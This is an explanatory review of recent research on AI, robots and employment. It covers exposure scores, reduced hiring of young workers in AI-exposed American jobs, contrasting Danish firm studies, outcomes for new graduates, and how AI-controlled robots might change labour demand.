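*The Urban-Rural Divide in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2026 study by Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, sets out a method for estimating how automation and AI affect employment and wages. In its calculations, automation lowers employment most in rural regions, and AI raises wages, perhaps slightly more in cities. But the 120 regions belong to no named country, and the study calls its panel an "illustrative calibration", so the figures show how the method would work and are not evidence about real places.

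The outside research that Tran and colleagues cite is more informative. The OECD estimates that about 32% of urban workers and 21% of rural workers are exposed to generative AI. In a study for the International Monetary Fund, Huang finds that the employment ratio fell more in American commuting zones with more exposure to AI between 2010 and 2021. Because that period ended before ChatGPT was released, the finding is limited evidence about language models.

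### Why exposure is not displacement

Sewing machine operators rank second of 774 occupations in exposure to robotics, although clothing factories use few robots because cloth is hard to handle. Their exposure score is high because sewing needs the abilities that roboticists are trying to reproduce, but the score doesn't measure whether they have succeeded. It also leaves out costs, safety rules and whether a robot would replace the worker or help. Sartor and colleagues therefore call it an upper bound on where robots could affect work.

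Legal work illustrates the same problem for AI. Sartor and colleagues use research by Mertens and co-authors, which found that language models could save a meaningful amount of time on 85% of legal tasks, but that experienced workers accepted only 49.8% of the models' answers. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate that the models could acceptably complete 42% of legal tasks, compared with 12% of construction tasks and 52% of computing tasks. These results pool 41 models released between 2023 and 2025, so they understate what current models can do. But even a model that could do every legal task would displace lawyers only if firms used it instead of them.

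The scores are also inconsistent with one another. Schaal reports a correlation of only 0.31 between Webb's measure, which compares patents with job tasks, and another based on AI benchmarks. Newer scores are more consistent, partly because many of them are based on ratings by language models.

Researchers can test for job losses from AI by checking whether occupations with high exposure scores shrink relative to others after AI arrives. The test fails if something else affects the same occupations at the same time, just as a slump in car sales could have distorted the robot estimates.

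### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known study of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which first appeared in August 2025 and in its latest version covers data through June 2026. It uses payroll records from ADP, a company that processes pay for American employers. The sample has between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, all at firms that appear in the data throughout. The study divides occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and follows employment in each from November 2022.

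Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

Some of the 19% gap may come from young people moving out of exposed jobs and into other ones, so it doesn't mean that 19% of their jobs disappeared. If 100 young workers were in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and ten moved from the first group to the second, the gap would be 18% (90 ÷ 110 = 0.82) even though everyone still had a job. Moving can't explain the whole gap, though, because total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the sample fell by about 2% while it grew in every older age group.

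The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, since young workers did not leave or lose their jobs much more often. Base pay did not respond, whereas in the American robot studies hourly wages fell along with employment. German factories that installed robots also hired fewer young people, so this pattern is not unique to AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also separate occupations by how people use AI in them, based on records from the AI company Anthropic. Employment of young workers fell where users mostly had AI do tasks for them, but employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers, where users mostly worked with AI. This supports sorting technologies by whether they replace or assist workers, and suggests that generative AI does both. However, the records can't show what employers did. A programmer who tells AI to write some code counts as automating the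 task, even if the programmer's job is secure.

Critics have suggested that rising interest rates caused the drop in hiring. In a February 2026 reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors argue that interest rates affect overall employment but don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so disproportionately. The gap kept widening after rates peaked, and it remains when technology firms and computer occupations are left out.

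The economists themselves raise several objections that are harder to answer. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, around the pandemic. The gap also shrinks when they adjust for the education each occupation requires. This might mean that graduates were losing ground for other reasons, or that AI is best at knowledge people learn from textbooks, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

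The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the economists' own summary, traces most of this difference to education, health care and public administration. The headline figures of 13% and 16% in the 2025 versions came from estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring, and the summary reports that such estimates have become more sensitive to the choice of method. The economists call their results early indicators rather than estimates of AI's effect. There is good evidence that young workers in exposed jobs have fallen behind, but how much of this AI caused is unknown.

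### Two studies of Denmark

Researchers in Denmark don't have to rely on exposure scores, because Danish data can show which firms and workers use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard reported in 2025 that chatbots had no measurable effect on pay or hours, and they keep this conclusion in the latest version of their paper, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026). They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked the answers to official records of earnings, hours and occupations. The workers were in eleven highly exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers.

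A comparison of Danish workers who used chatbots with similar workers who did not, before and after chatbots arrived, rules out average effects on earnings and hours larger than 2% by December 2024. Employment also changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not. Young people in exposed occupations lost ground in Denmark, as they did in America, but the firms that adopted chatbots did not cause this. This finding is the most direct challenge to the claim that AI caused the American gap.

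Chatbots did change work in other ways. About 17% of users whose employers promoted chatbots had taken on new tasks because of them, such as checking AI's output, compared with 8% of other users. Most users who saved time spent it on other work. Chatbot users were also more likely to have switched occupation, and the earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people. Too few people switched to affect average earnings. Chatbots also may not have caused the switches, since ambitious people may be more likely both to try chatbots and to change jobs.

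Comparing workplaces misses any effect common to all of them, as it does in research on computers. Even where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used them.

A newer paper from Denmark's central bank, *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), finds an effect where Humlum and Vestergaard find none. It tracks the monthly payrolls of firms that first used AI in 2023. It estimates each firm's growth path from 2021 and 2022 data, then measures how far the firm later departs from that path, compared with firms in the same industry that reported no AI use.

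| Employment at 2023 adopters | Compared with trend by late 2025 |
|---|---|
| All adopters | −11% |
| Firms with fewer than 100 full-time workers | About −15% |
| Larger firms | No clear change |
| AI-exposed occupations | −25% |
| Other occupations | −7% |

As in the American payroll data, the firms hired fewer people instead of dismissing more, and wages were unaffected. The declines were largest among young, university-educated workers.

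The later end date explains only part of the disagreement between the two Danish studies. The central bank estimates that adopters were already 6% below trend after two years, so some of the gap should have been visible by the end of 2024. The studies also cover different groups of workers and define adoption differently. In one, adoption is measured by whether employers encouraged chatbot use, and in the other by whether firms used any AI.

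The central bank's result depends heavily on its trends, which cover only two years of recovery from the pandemic. If small adopters grew unusually fast in those years and then slowed for reasons unrelated to AI, they would fall steadily further behind their projected path, as they do in the results. Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the difference. Firms that chose AI may have had a broader plan to grow with fewer staff. The difference is concentrated in exposed occupations, which makes AI a plausible cause, but this evidence is weaker than evidence from a natural experiment.

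Neither study finds a fall in national employment. Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026) reports that Signe Krogstrup, a governor of the central bank, thinks people who would have joined these firms found work elsewhere. Robots usually have the opposite effect, with the firms that buy them adding staff and their competitors often losing jobs. Bonin and colleagues also calculate that firms' adoption of AI explains only about a quarter of the job losses associated with AI exposure across industries. The rest occurs because exposed industries contain more firms that were shrinking anyway.

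Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, propose a way to study whether AI will act like robots or like earlier information technology, using data from firms in 41 countries. They separate a productivity effect, which changes demand for all workers at a firm that adopts AI, from changes in the tasks of particular groups of workers. A firm's total headcount alone isn't enough to tell these effects apart.

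### Graduates and missing white-collar jobs

American evidence on new graduates is also mixed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that among graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, employment just after graduation fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, find no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026. They compare recent graduates with older graduates and young people without degrees. The result holds when they also count people who want a job but aren't looking for one.

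These findings can both be right. Fairlie and Wu's main comparison covers graduates in every subject, so losses in a few subjects could be too small to detect in a household survey. A graduate who takes a shop job because they can't find work as a programmer also doesn't count as unemployed. The Census paper attributes part of the fall in earnings to moves into lower-paying sectors. Such moves can lower graduates' earnings even if no employer cuts pay, which would reconcile the fall with steady base pay in the ADP data.

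*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which finds that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from firms hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs. The report names AI only as a possible cause.

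That caution is sensible because the fall began five months after ChatGPT's release, and in September 2023 only 3.7% of American employers used AI to produce goods or services, according to the Census figures that Esposito and Zhang cite. Use by so few employers could hardly have started a national decline, though AI might have contributed to it later. The 1.5 million figure also depends on the assumption that white-collar employment would have kept growing at its old pace. Only 700,000 of those jobs disappeared, and the other 800,000 are jobs that would have been added at that pace.

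### When losses and gains should appear

Early statistics may make any new technology look worse for jobs than it turns out to be. Esposito and Zhang, who work at the AI company micro1, explain this by comparing an established firm with a new one. A software company that already has customers can use AI to answer their questions and soon needs fewer staff. An entrepreneur who uses AI to write a new program still has to test it, find customers and raise money before hiring anyone. Lost jobs therefore appear in payroll data before new ones, even if the two eventually balance.

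They look for this sequence in 84 American industries during the spread of computers. By 1982, industries with one standard deviation more exposure to automation had lost additional jobs at firms founded before 1977, equal to 5.0% of the industry's 1978 employment, with a standard error of 1.8. Newer firms had offset only 0.8%. By 1998, the extra loss at older firms was 9.4% and the extra gain at newer firms was 5.9%, but the standard errors were about 7. So there is decent evidence for the early losses but very little for the later recovery.

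Their model estimates how AI could affect paid working hours in the whole economy. AI becomes 50% more efficient, and starting a new project takes founders less effort. Existing firms need time to sell more. The results depend on how quickly the improvement arrives:

| How AI improves | Largest fall in paid hours | Hours recover after | Hours after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | −4.6% | 3 years | +0.3% |
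| Over about seven years | −0.2% | 7 years | +0.3% |

American data through early 2026 clearly don't show a fall of 4.6%. They also show no clear difference between industries with more and less exposure to language models. Existing workplaces in industries with one standard deviation more exposure lost an extra 1.1% of 2019 employment, with a standard error of 1.9. That fits the gradual case in the model, but Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that the data would look the same if AI had no effect.

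The lack of visible job losses across industries isn't strong evidence that AI is harmless, nor does the drop in young people's hiring strongly suggest a lasting loss. The model predicts that differences will appear first in the hiring of new entrants to exposed jobs. The ADP data fit this early stage but can't show whether a recovery will follow.

Two studies that Esposito and Zhang cite find 10–20% more new businesses in industries where AI can help with starting one. One also finds growth in employment and wages. But most of this evidence comes from business applications and registrations, and national data don't yet show more jobs at newly opened workplaces in industries exposed to AI.

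The recovery in the model is less certain than the table suggests. If people have a strong enough tendency to work less as they get richer, paid hours are still about 0.5% lower after 15 years. The model also assumes that AI improves by a fixed amount and then stops. If it keeps improving, firms could automate more tasks before new businesses have replaced the jobs lost in the first round, and they could automate the new businesses' work too. An early loss followed by a recovery is therefore plausible, but economists who see an early loss can't assume that a recovery will follow.

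### Robots controlled by AI

AI-controlled robots combine two technologies that economists have mostly studied separately. Researchers now train robot foundation models, AI models meant to control many kinds of robot and handle unfamiliar objects and places. A robot that could handle them reliably might work on building sites and in warehouses that engineers can't set up for robots the way they set up a car plant.

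This ability to generalise is still largely unproven. Sartor and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that humanoid robots had not yet proved useful for handling work, although investment and large collections of training data could improve them quickly. The occupations they rank as most exposed, such as pile-driver operators, loggers and lorry drivers, are therefore those where robots might be used if the research succeeds.

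The IFR's count of 5 million industrial robots can't show how many are controlled by AI. The IFR defines an industrial robot by how it moves and whether people can reprogram it, so an arm that follows a fixed program and an arm controlled by a foundation model each count as one robot. A driverless lorry doesn't count because it isn't a manipulator. This definition made robots easy to study, but it could leave out many of the machines that will affect employment next.

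Robots that need less programming could also be worth buying in more places. Take the earlier invented robot, which does the work of three people for $63 an hour, and suppose AI halves the two-thirds of the cost that goes on everything except the robot itself. The robot then costs $42 an hour:

| Hourly wage | Labour replaced per hour | Saving at $63 | Saving at $42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $90 | 30% | 53% |
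| $20 | $60 | None, so the firm keeps its workers | 30% |

Where workers earn $30, robots already do these tasks, so cheaper robots displace no more workers from them, and the extra savings can raise output. Where workers earn $20, firms now start replacing them and save 30%, slightly less than the simplest version of the task model requires for total employment to rise. Better control software could therefore help employment in high-wage factories while displacing workers in low-wage ones. The exposure scores are consistent with this, since the lowest-paid occupations tend to be the most exposed to robotics.

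The estimate of six local jobs lost per robot is a poor guide to these machines because it comes mostly from car plants and other factories, which can sell to distant customers. German carmakers may have won business from other regions or countries by automating, but builders, cleaners and bus companies couldn't win much this way because they sell mainly to local customers. But those local customers would receive more of the savings and could spend them nearby. We can't tell from factory data which effect would be larger.

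A robot's effect on jobs could also change after a firm has installed it. Giving a conventional robot a new task usually requires more programming and often new equipment. If a foundation model lets a robot learn a task from a software update, a warehouse could replace more packers without buying another machine. Estimates of jobs lost per robot made before the update would then be too low. In European sectors that already had robots, adding more was associated with less job growth where ICT investment was higher. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to forecast the effects of AI-controlled robots by adding separate estimates for robots and software.
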